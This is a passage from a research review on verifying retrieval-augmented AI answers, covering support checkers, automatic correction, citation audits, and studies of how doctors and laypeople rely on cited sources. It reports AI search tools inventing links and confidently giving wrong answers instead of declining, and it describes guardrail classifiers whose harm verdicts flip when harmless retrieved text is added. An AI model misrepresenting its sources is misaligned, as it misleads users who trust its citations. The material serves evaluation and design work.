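The instruction to ignore outside knowledge makes this unavoidable. If a developer deleted it, a well-informed checking model might reject an answer about an invented hot-dog championship, but it might also reject a correct answer based on that morning's news because its training ended months ago. Developers use retrieval partly to override what a model learned in training, so letting the checking model reject documents based on its training would defeat that purpose.

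The company has better remedies outside the checker. It can remove old policies, show the document's date beside the answer, or look for a second, independent source. In normal use, GauntletScore also searches the web and public records and weighs what it finds, but Hobbs and Hinson turned this off for the benchmark, so its score doesn't measure how well that works.

The checker receives the same chunks as the model that wrote the answer, so it also can't detect what the search missed, such as an exception for part-time staff. NVIDIA's example prompt omits the user's question too, so the checker can't test whether the answer addresses it. When Leung and colleagues' system gave a defendant's 30-day appeal period instead of his five-year sentence, this kind of check could have passed the answer if the passage mentioned the 30 days.

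### Letting a second model rewrite the answer

A system can try to repair an answer instead of refusing to give one. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (Han, Avestimehr and He, 2025) describes a pipeline in which one model detects and explains hallucinations, and a second uses the explanations to write corrected answers. The paper reports 80.7% accuracy for the second model.

Correction can work well on clear-cut errors. ChatDRex, a research assistant for finding new uses for existing drugs, rejected a draft's claim that the cancer drug imatinib targets the gene *EGFR* and changed the answer to *ABL1*, which the evidence supported. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* describes the test. All ten prepared cases contained an unsupported conclusion, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would introduce errors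 into correct answers.

Mulakkayala and colleagues did look at this. Their detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and they repaired the doubtful claims in three ways. In one example, the source said only that a woman could be sentenced to 15 years in prison, but the answer added that she had been arrested on March 26:

- Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct sentence length.
- Replacement inserted the matching sentence from the source.
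- Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Replacement did badly on a restaurant review. The answer called the ambiance classy and casual, and the program replaced this with the source's complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". A reader who checked the new sentence would find it in the source and might never learn that it had replaced a statement about the ambiance.

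Deletion kept 64% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80%. In the ratings of all three judge models, deletion removed the most unsupported content and rewriting the least, but the size of the effect varied widely. Deletion cut the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points in one judge's ratings and by four in another's. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the judges rated as faulty 74% to 98% of the flagged answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

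The 916 answers included 176 such clean answers, and the pipeline edited 83.5% of them. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text in these answers. Some edits may have removed errors the annotators missed, but others probably damaged sound answers.

A user who sees only the repaired text cannot tell that a sentence was removed, restore it if it was correct, or learn that the system had difficulty with the question. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how much of the text remained after repair, but not what readers saw or whether they were better off. A safer design would mark each change as a word processor does, show the source passage that prompted it, and let the reader restore the original. This design would also need testing, since people might accept marked edits as readily as unmarked ones.

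### Guardrail models can change their verdicts when retrieved text is added

Some guardrail models judge whether a request or response is harmful, not whether a source supports it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models with and without ordinary Wikipedia passages added to the input. The passages were harmless, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

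Adding text changed the guardrail models' verdicts on about 11% of requests and 8% of responses, on average. A correct verdict became wrong in 72% of the changes on requests, and in 64% of 150 changes on responses that the researchers labelled by hand. A single added passage was enough to cause much of the instability. Having the guardrail model reason more helped only slightly, as did a prompt that took account of the added text.

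These rates don't apply to support checkers, whose verdicts should depend on the retrieved text. But a RAG system may use both support and harm checks. A developer who tested the harm check on questions alone could overestimate its reliability in the finished product, where it may receive the question together with several passages.

### Stacking guardrails: patient messages

One way to catch errors that a single guardrail misses is to add more guardrails. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, using 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The guardrails had to flag messages that described a hazard, such as a heart problem or a child's overdose. Physicians had identified 165 such messages.

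The researchers tested three frontier models with a prompt to put safety first. They then added retrieval of eight similar past messages with physicians' labels. They ran the same comparison on 41 scenarios written by physicians.

| Model | Hazards caught in scripted scenarios, without → with retrieval | Hazards caught in real messages, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% → 100% | 30% → 22% |
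| GPT-5.5 | 85% → 100% | 32% → 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 74% | 2% → 2% |

A hospital that had tested only the scripted scenarios would have concluded that retrieval nearly solved the problem. Basu and colleagues suggest that the patients' informal wording made it harder to find useful examples, which is plausible, but the study did not test this separately.

The researchers also tried a four-part combination based on published guidance for health AI: a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieval, and a separate classifier trained to spot hazards. The filter let every test message through. A message then counted as hazardous only if both the classifier and Claude with retrieval flagged it, so the combination could catch no more than the 36 hazards that Claude found with retrieval, or 22%. Requiring guardrails to agree reduces false alarms but misses any hazard that one of them misses,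 while accepting a flag from any one of them catches more hazards but raises more false alarms.

No single tool or combination caught 80% of hazards while correctly clearing 80% of harmless messages, the target for use without a physician. Some settings did catch enough hazards if clinicians reviewed every flag. One, a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, caught 85.5%. For every 1,000 messages, it flagged 729 for review and missed 12 hazards. This is a poor tradeoff because about 4% of the 271 messages clinicians could skip would describe a hazard, roughly half the rate among all messages. The study also used past messages, so it could not show how many hazards clinicians would spot while reviewing so many false alarms.

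### A climate policy tool designed for checking

In *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024) assumed that some errors would get past every automatic check. Their prototype, Queried, answers questions about individual climate laws and policies, which average 80 pages and sometimes exceed 1,000.

Queried places the cited passages beside the answer and highlights which passage goes with each statement. It also emphasises the part of each passage most likely to matter. If the model declines to answer, the user gets a neutral summary of the retrieved passages. Such a summary would have helped the employee asking about parental leave more than NeMo's refusal did.

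Juhasz and colleagues' system displays three verdicts below each answer, each from a different automatic checker that tests whether the sources support the answer. One failure means the user should check the answer closely, and two or more indicate a serious problem. The team chose this display after comparing five checkers on 15,403 answers and finding that the checkers often disagreed. Two checkers built on Llama models had an agreement score of only 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. The team had no reliable human labels to show which was right. Showing the disagreement is more honest than averaging the verdicts, but it gives a policy analyst little basis for deciding which checker to believe, other than reading the passage.

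The checkers test whether an answer matches the document, because the team treats official laws and policies as high-quality sources. This is sensible for questions about what a law says, though the checkers won't detect whether a later law has amended it. Missing passages are a bigger problem, because the chosen search method's top 20 results included only 48% of the passages that another model judged relevant. An answer could therefore match every highlighted passage and still omit an exception that changes the conclusion.

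Juhasz and colleagues tested the search methods, models and checkers on a large scale, but they did not test whether people using Queried caught more errors. The layout makes a claim easier to check once someone decides to check it. It may also lead more people to check, but establishing that would take an experiment with users.

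## Source links in AI search: whether they support the answer and whether people open them

Unlike Queried, which places the source passage beside the answer, most AI search tools attach links. A link can expose an error only if the linked page bears on the claim and the user opens and reads it. Researchers have mostly studied link quality and link use separately, with different results for each.

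### Citation precision and recall

Suppose someone asks an AI search tool about a bridge and gets an answer of four sentences with four links.

| Sentence in the answer | Links | What the linked pages contain | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A | A gives 1932 | Yes |
| It cost £4 million and took six years to build. | B, C | B gives the cost, C the building time | Yes, by B and C together |
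| About 90,000 vehicles cross it every day. | D | D gives 60,000 | No |
| It is the longest steel arch in the country. | None | | No |

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their links fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of links that support their sentence:

*citation recall = sentences fully supported by their links ÷ all sentences that make a claim about the world*

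*citation precision = links that support their sentence ÷ all links*

In this answer, recall is two out of four, or 50%, and precision is three out of four, or 75%. Links B and C each support only half of their sentence, but they count because together they support all of it and neither does so alone.

An answer needs both high recall and high precision. A tool could raise its recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence, but its precision would be low because most of those pages would be irrelevant. A tool that gave one good link in a long answer would have perfect precision, but the reader could check almost none of the answer. An answer can score 100% on both measures and still be false, because the pages it cites can be wrong.

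The definitions come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), who applied them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* to four early tools: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each tool and had people judge the responses. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%, almost the same as in the bridge example. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but linked to a NASA page about a different achievement, the telescope's first confirmation of such a planet.

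Responses that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate links (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains this, because text copied from a page matches the page but often doesn't answer the question. Users who picked the tool that seemed most helpful would have tended to get less accurate links.

### Audits of general search tools since 2025

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of whether newer tools could find the right page. Researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned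 the original article in its first three results.

When the tools couldn't answer a question, they generally gave a wrong or speculative answer instead of declining. Some tools made up links, and some linked to copies of the article on other sites. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. People rarely ask a search tool to trace an excerpt, so the test doesn't measure how often links support ordinary answers. An invented link is one of the easier failures to discover because users only have to click it.

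The largest audit so far looked at subtler failures. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycle repair. In spring 2026 they put them to ten models:

- GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic
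- Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google
- Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, with and without reasoning
- Sonar and Sonar Reasoning Pro from Perplexity

They downloaded the linked pages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each page with the text that cited it. Of the 761,495 citations they could assess, 30.6% failed because the page offered no support or only tangential evidence. They also measured whether each page was a suitable type of source for its subject. For example, a personal blog might be suitable for a recipe but not for a medical question. On this measure, 27.1% failed, and the rate was higher for medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than for other subjects (21.1%).

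Models that were good at choosing suitable sources were often bad at citing sources that supported their claims, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% of its citations didn't support the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% of its citations, and 12.3% didn't support the claim. Readers can discover that a claim is unsupported by opening the link, but if the link leads to a marketing page that does contain the claim, they may come away more convinced of something false.

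Models that give the same answer can link to different sources. All ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

The overall rate of unsupported citations probably understates the problem. GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 200 citations, but Seo and colleagues passed a citation even if the answer had dropped an important qualification or reversed what the page said. They also couldn't download the pages behind more than a third of the citations, and pages from forums and social media were especially likely to be missing.

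The ranking of providers is less certain. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers checked two sentences around each citation marker, whereas Anthropic's and Google's systems return citations in structured blocks. This could explain some of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude. Search products also change from week to week, and the researchers warn that the order could reverse within a few months.

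Even when the failure rate per link is low, many answers can contain a bad link. About 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations lacked support, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 63% of its answers contained at least one unsupported citation. Someone who opened one link at random would have about a one in eight chance of finding an unsupported citation, so one link that checks out is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is supported.

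Depending on the model, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations linked to pages that were no longer accessible. One answer about US climate projections cited the national climate assessment, an excellent source, but linked to a government web address that had gone offline months earlier.

Upgrading the model can make answers more accurate without improving how well the cited sources support them. Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews before and after Google moved them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On the 158 questions it could compare, the share of overviews with a wrong answer fell from 11% to 6%, but the share that answered correctly and included at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. In a larger sample of Gemini 3 overviews, the cited sources supported 67% of individual claims.

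Oumi compared each claim with the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to, so a reader who read the whole page might find support for more of the claims. Google, quoted in the Miami Herald, objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The objection is fair about the exact rates, but it doesn't explain why support fell when the questions stayed the same.

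Links may also lead to text that another model wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four popular generative search engines and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which classified about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-generated pages can be accurate, but a reader who treats such a page as independent confirmation may be reading another model's version of the same error.

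### Audits of medical answers

In medicine, AI models now rarely invent references outright. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

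Only 0.6% of these errors were invented references. In 77% of them, the reference gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article, so a reader who checks only that the link works would wrongly conclude that the reference is correct.

Software can catch most of these mistakes before anyone sees them. Shin and colleagues tested an automatic check on 270 references that experts had already judged. It found 60 of the 62 bad ones and, based on its reported specificity, wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. A correct reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows, and general support checkers do much worse, probably because it is harder to tell whether a passage supports a claim than whether a number and a title belong to the same article.

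*Confident but unsupported* tested citations without a live search. The researchers gathered PubMed titles and abstracts for 47 drugs and asked five models how likely each drug was to injure the liver. The models were Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one version, the models had to rely only on the supplied records, and every response with citations cited only those records. The models also described the strength of the cited evidence correctly in 91% to 100% of these responses, but the prompt had already told them how strong it was.

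The supplied set contained no direct evidence for 38 of the drugs. The prompt told the models to decline in such cases, and all five did so for all 38. When they relied on memory instead, they declined only 5% to 33% of the time. The instruction therefore worked well, at least when the researchers had already sorted the evidence.

The search behind the set was weaker and missed direct evidence on five of 14 drugs, which the researchers found when they went back to PubMed. A user asking about one of those five would be told there was no direct evidence, and could not discover the omission by checking the links in the reply.

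### An experiment with explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how links to good sources affect people. They began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it.

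The main experiment followed in August 2024, with 308 adults in the United States. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" For each question they saw a response from an AI called Theta. Theta didn't exist. The researchers had prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so that they could control three things:

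- whether the answer was right or wrong
- whether an explanation of up to 180 words followed it
- whether three links came with it

This gives eight combinations, and each participant saw all of them once, randomly matched to questions. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. The researchers looked through the linked pages and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate.

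The questions came from two National Geographic Kids books of odd facts. The researchers drafted 32, tried them on 50 people without help, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so people's hunches about these questions tend to be wrong. This explains why the scores in the second row of the results are so low, because when Theta was wrong, it usually confirmed what people already thought.

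| Share of participants who answered correctly | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Participants accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 83% with an explanation, 68% with links and 77% with both. This acceptance rate is the measure that suits ordinary search. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from the results because participants gave no answer of their own before seeing Theta's.

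Links made people agree with Theta more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, and this difference was statistically significant. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often in both cases. The harm from explanations is less certain than it looks in the table. By a rough calculation, chance could explain the drop from 21.8% to 17.2%, but is unlikely to explain the ten-point gain from links.

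Links did not make people appropriately unsure of their answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' average confidence rose from 4.92 without links to 5.43 with them on a seven-point scale, even though two-thirds still answered incorrectly.

Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit when the AI was wrong, but it also helped people accept correct answers. The better design therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, far less often than current systems. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would answer more questions correctly with both links and an explanation than with links alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, participants would score 74% with both and 69% with links alone.

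A company that judged the two designs by average accuracy would therefore choose the one whose users accept more of the AI's errors. That may be reasonable for trivia, but less so where accepting one error can do more damage than rejecting several true statements. People would probably also treat a more reliable AI differently, and the experiment can't show how.

### When an explanation contradicts itself

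Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that ChatGPT had produced without prompting. On the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. By those figures, Brazil has just under half of the continent's population, well short of two-thirds.

Participants answered correctly in 30.3% of cases when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. With no explanation, the figure was about 27%, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the added persuasiveness of an explanation.

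Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions or assign them at random. They occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier than the other nine for unrelated reasons. Even with a contradiction present, nearly 70% of participants agreed with an answer that its own explanation refuted. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. This could help with such errors, but nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained no contradictions.

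### Who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Another 33 did so for one question, 18 for two, 23 for three, and 45 for all four questions that came with links. Participants opened a link in about 26% of the cases where they could. The rate was slightly lower when the response included an explanation, but the difference was only marginally significant.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. This difference of about 13 percentage points may not be the effect of opening a link, because the researchers randomly chose which responses came with links but let participants choose whether to open them. Participants who opened links may have been more careful or already doubtful, and might have done better anyway. They spent about twice as long on each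 question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08).

The 13-point difference could also understate the effect of opening a link. People who already knew the right answer had little reason to open one, and they would have raised the score of the group that didn't. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 13 points.

Participants corrected 27.4% of Theta's wrong answers when links were present and 19.5% when they weren't, averaged over responses with and without explanations. Because links were randomly assigned, this gain of about eight percentage points is causal, but it is the effect of offering links, most of which participants didn't open.

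### Clicks in everyday searches

Outside experiments, people open far fewer links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. The records included 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

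The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Pew repeated the searches in April to recover the summaries, which may have changed by then, and it counted only the first three links in each. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". But the error would have to be very large for the true rate to be close to the one in the experiment.

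The difference between 8% and 15% may not be due to summaries alone. Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, and people may click less on the results of such searches anyway. In ProMarket, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen describe a randomised field experiment that avoids this problem. More than 1,000 people installed a browser extension in early 2026 that hid AI Overviews from some of them for two weeks. Where an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5% (Agarwal, 2026).

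The ordinary search results matter for error correction because they are often the easiest second source for a reader to check. The man who asked when Hulk Hogan had died discovered Google's mistake from a headline just below the overview. He didn't need to click on anything, so click rates understate how much checking people do. But when an overview satisfies most readers, fewer of them look further down the page.

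How often people check sources depends heavily on the setting. In Kim and colleagues' first study, with a researcher watching over video, participants checked sources in 64% of the cases where they had them. Participants in the online experiment did so in 26%. They were paid to answer hard questions, and the links were the only permitted way to check. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg has much less reason to open a source. The 1% rate in Pew's data therefore doesn't prove that people are careless when it matters, because the data don't separate out the searches in which a mistake would have had serious consequences.

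### How much more opening links would achieve

The experiment allows a rough estimate of how many errors remained because people didn't open the links. Participants saw 616 wrong answers with links. They opened a link in 154 cases and opened none in the other 462. Their own final answer was wrong in about 447 of the 616 cases.

If opening a link really did raise accuracy by 13 points and everyone had opened one, about 59 more answers would have been right, eliminating 13% of the remaining errors.

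A more generous estimate assumes that the causal gain of eight points came entirely from cases where people opened links. They did so in a quarter of the cases, so the gain in those cases must have been about 32 points. The same gain in the other 462 cases would correct about 147 more answers, or a third of the remaining errors. This is probably too optimistic, because it implies that the people who opened links would have been right only 5% of the time without them.

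On either assumption, most of the errors would have gone uncorrected, even though the pages were real and relevant. Some participants may have opened only one of the three pages and found nothing useful on it. Others may have missed the relevant sentence, misread it, or trusted Theta over the page. The click records don't show which of these happened, but they do show that getting people to open a source solves only part of the problem, at least when the question is hard and the wrong answer sounds plausible.

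In everyday search, the lack of clicks is a much tighter limit on corrections. If 1,000 people see a wrong summary and 1% of them open one of its links, ten people reach a source. If 37% of those ten then settle on the right answer, as in the experiment, about four people will have opened a link and corrected the error. Ordinary questions are mostly easier than the experiment's, so more than four of the ten might succeed. But at the rate of unsupported citations found in the 2026 audits, some of the ten would open a page that couldn't help them.

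Persuading people to click more would raise that limit. Showing the deciding passage on the page itself would remove the need to click and to search a long document for the right sentence.

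## The CORA study: doctors judging answers by their citations

When doctors tested CORA, the dermatology assistant, Chanda and colleagues put the cited passages on the screen beside the answer, so there were no links to open. They highlighted the relevant sentences and required a verdict on every passage before the doctor could continue. Most people skip this check in ordinary search, but these doctors could not, so the study gives a rare view of how well doctors judge a source once it is in front of them.

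### How CORA finds its evidence

For exam-style questions, CORA draws on 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. One language model directs the search and another writes the answer:

1. The directing model chooses what to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The search program fetches the 50 closest passages.
3. The directing model judges whether those passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it states what is missing, rewrites the query to look for that, and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
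4. After reranking, the best ten passages go to the answering model, which must rely only on them and list the ones it used.

On a multiple-choice question, the answering model gives only the letter of its choice and the list of passages. It does not explain how a passage leads to the answer, so the doctor has to work that out.

CORA classified its evidence as sufficient for 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%), and the benchmark comparison covers only those questions. Retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy on them from 92.7% to 93.0%, and raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a much weaker model, from 76.9% to 85.5%. The gains were larger on questions drawn from case reports published after the models' training ended, where GPT-5 improved from 77.1% to 80.5% and Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%. These results also cover only the questions that passed the sufficiency check, which were 44% of the total.

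We can conclude little from these results about the other half of the questions. A clinic would have to decide whether CORA should answer them. If it declined, doctors would get no help with most questions of this kind. If it answered, its accuracy and citations would probably be worse than in the study. Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In the doctors' study, CORA gave wrong answers to about one in eight of the questions that three people rated.

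### What the doctors did

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 doctors from 21 countries, three of them still training in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions from a pool of 320, for a total of 736 decisions. The doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's choice with the passages it cited. For each passage, the doctor was to answer the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?", whether or not they thought CORA was right. They could then keep or change their first answer.

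Nobody told the doctors which answers were correct, and they had agreed not to look anything up. The researchers hid the name of each guideline or textbook so that the source's reputation would not affect the ratings. They expected the whole session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes to answer each question, read up to five passages and answer again.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 doctors improving, eight staying level and one getting worse. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. They were right both times in 498 other decisions and wrong both times in 105.

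This table divides the decisions again, by whether CORA was right, to show how its advice contributed. The first two rows come from the published counts, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right at the end | Doctor wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
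| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The first row gives relative AI reliance (RAIR), and the second gives relative self-reliance (RSR):

*RAIR = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%*

*RSR = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%*

The doctors took good advice about two-thirds of the time and resisted bad advice at about the same rate, so they were far from deferring blindly.

Rejecting correct advice was a more common mistake than the "false reliance" in the paper's title. Of the 128 wrong final answers, doctors had rejected correct advice from CORA in 61 and given up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17. In six more cases, the doctor abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's. Those doctors may have changed their minds or misclicked, but CORA's errors can't have caused the six losses, so the figure of 23 lost answers somewhat overstates the harm from bad advice.

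CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors were right in 82.6%. Overall, the doctors' checking introduced more errors than it corrected, and a doctor who accepted every answer would have done better. This doesn't justify always accepting CORA's answers, because the test used exam questions for which CORA had already found evidence, and models do well on exams. A doctor with a patient in the room can also notice things that a written case leaves out.

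The last row is also discouraging. In 44 decisions, the doctor's initial answer and CORA's answer were both wrong. The doctor had several passages from guidelines or a textbook to read, but none of these decisions ended in the right answer. Every correction in the study came from adopting CORA's answer.

### What a supportive citation did to their decisions

Chanda and colleagues then divided the same cases by whether the doctor had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

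| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors were much more willing to accept CORA's answer when the citations looked supportive, whether the answer was right or wrong. In 15 of the 17 cases where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they had marked a citation as supportive.

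Doctors had good reason to consider whether citations supported CORA's answers. Three doctors rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those for which at least two doctors found a supportive citation, but only 65.8% of the others. If a clinic had treated the lack of a supportive citation as a warning, these percentages imply that it would have received 38 warnings, 13 on wrong answers and 25 on right ones. The other 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers would have passed without a warning because at least two doctors found a supportive citation for each.

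Careful reading by specialists caught roughly half of the wrong answers, and about two-thirds of their alarms were false. The automatic checkers in earlier sections faced a different task, so the rates aren't comparable, but the tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms is the same. This tradeoff also helps explain why doctors turned down so much good advice. In the 75 cases where the doctors found no supportive citation and only one of CORA and the doctor was right, CORA was right in 50 and the doctor in 25. The doctors mostly stuck with their own answers, so they kept 23 right ones and missed 33 corrections.

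### How a passage can fit the patient and prove nothing

According to Chanda and colleagues, the misleading sources tended to address the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, but lack the evidence needed to determine which answer was correct.

One question in the study required telling apart two forms of rosacea. One form mainly causes lasting redness and visible blood vessels, while the other also causes bumps and pustules. Suppose a patient has no bumps, but the system picks the second form and cites a passage about redness across the nose and cheeks. The passage mentions the disease and matches the patient, but redness is common to both forms, so it doesn't support one over the other. A doctor who asks only whether the passage fits will say yes. It is more useful to ask whether the passage fits the other answer less well, but nothing on the screen prompted doctors to do so.

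Two features of the display may have made this mistake easier. First, the highlighting drew attention to sentences that matched the topic, because it marked sentences relevant to the question or to any of the answer options. The highlighting model wasn't given CORA's choice, so it couldn't use that choice to select sentences. Second, CORA showed the passages its answering model had listed for its own choice, so a doctor who had picked a different option saw nothing retrieved for that option.

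Chanda and colleagues argue that a citation of this kind may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes a claim look verified. They also claim that when CORA was wrong, "no cited source could have truly supported it". This second claim goes too far, because a current guideline can contradict the answer key of an old exam question. The study would then count a doctor who followed the guideline as misled by a citation. It is unclear how many of the 15 cases were like this, but probably not most of them.

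The CORA study's proposed remedies include a flag when the search was weak, a label that separates sources that prove an answer from those that merely match its subject, and a compulsory check before a doctor changes an answer. The label seems the most promising, if it can be built, because it addresses the doctors' confusion between the two kinds of source. A compulsory check looks weaker, because the doctors had already completed one for every passage, and in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged a citation for a wrong answer supportive, they still changed a right answer. A more specific check might work better, such as asking the doctor to select the sentence that rules out their first answer. Another option would be to show the best passage for the doctor's own answer next to the best one for CORA's. Neither has been tested.

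### How much the citations themselves contributed

The finding about resistance to wrong advice is based on 48 decisions, 23 of them with a citation the doctor judged supportive. The resistance rate in those 23 was 34.8% (8 of 23), with a 95% interval of 17% to 53%. Even with so few decisions, the gap between that rate and the 23 of 25 in the remaining decisions is far too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the 48 decisions aren't fully independent, because several doctors often saw the same question, and a few unusually persuasive passages could account for much of the effect.

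The larger doubt is whether supportive citations caused the doctors to switch answers. The doctors rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A doctor who was unsure of the first answer and found CORA's more plausible might have already changed their mind before rating the passages, rated them generously as a result, and would have switched without them. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that varies the answer and the evidence separately. Chanda and colleagues describe one that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages at all.

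The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the sources. Some of it could have come from thinking about the question twice. The doctors also gave their first answers without any reference material, which is a weak baseline. Two earlier randomised trials used a stronger one by letting the comparison group use conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by a statistically uncertain two points in a trial of diagnosis and by 6.5 points in a trial of treatment decisions, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026).

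There is a little evidence on showing the passages without the answer. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a radiologist answered 104 questions unaided and got 53 right. The same radiologist got 71 right when given the passages the system had retrieved but no AI answer. This was one person answering the same questions a second time, but it suggests that good passages can help a specialist even without an AI answer. A hospital worried about doctors deferring to the AI could show the passages first and the answer afterwards.

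Advice without citations can also mislead professionals. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists an assistant for spotting prescribing errors. Retrieval had not improved the study's best model, so the pharmacists used that model without retrieval. Overall accuracy was 61% with the assistant and 46% without, a difference that chance could explain. On wrong dosages, accuracy fell from 52% without the assistant to 43% with it. Explanations may have a similar effect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used a tool that explained its skin diagnoses in plain language. Fluent wrong answers swayed people with clinical training much less, but still swayed them.

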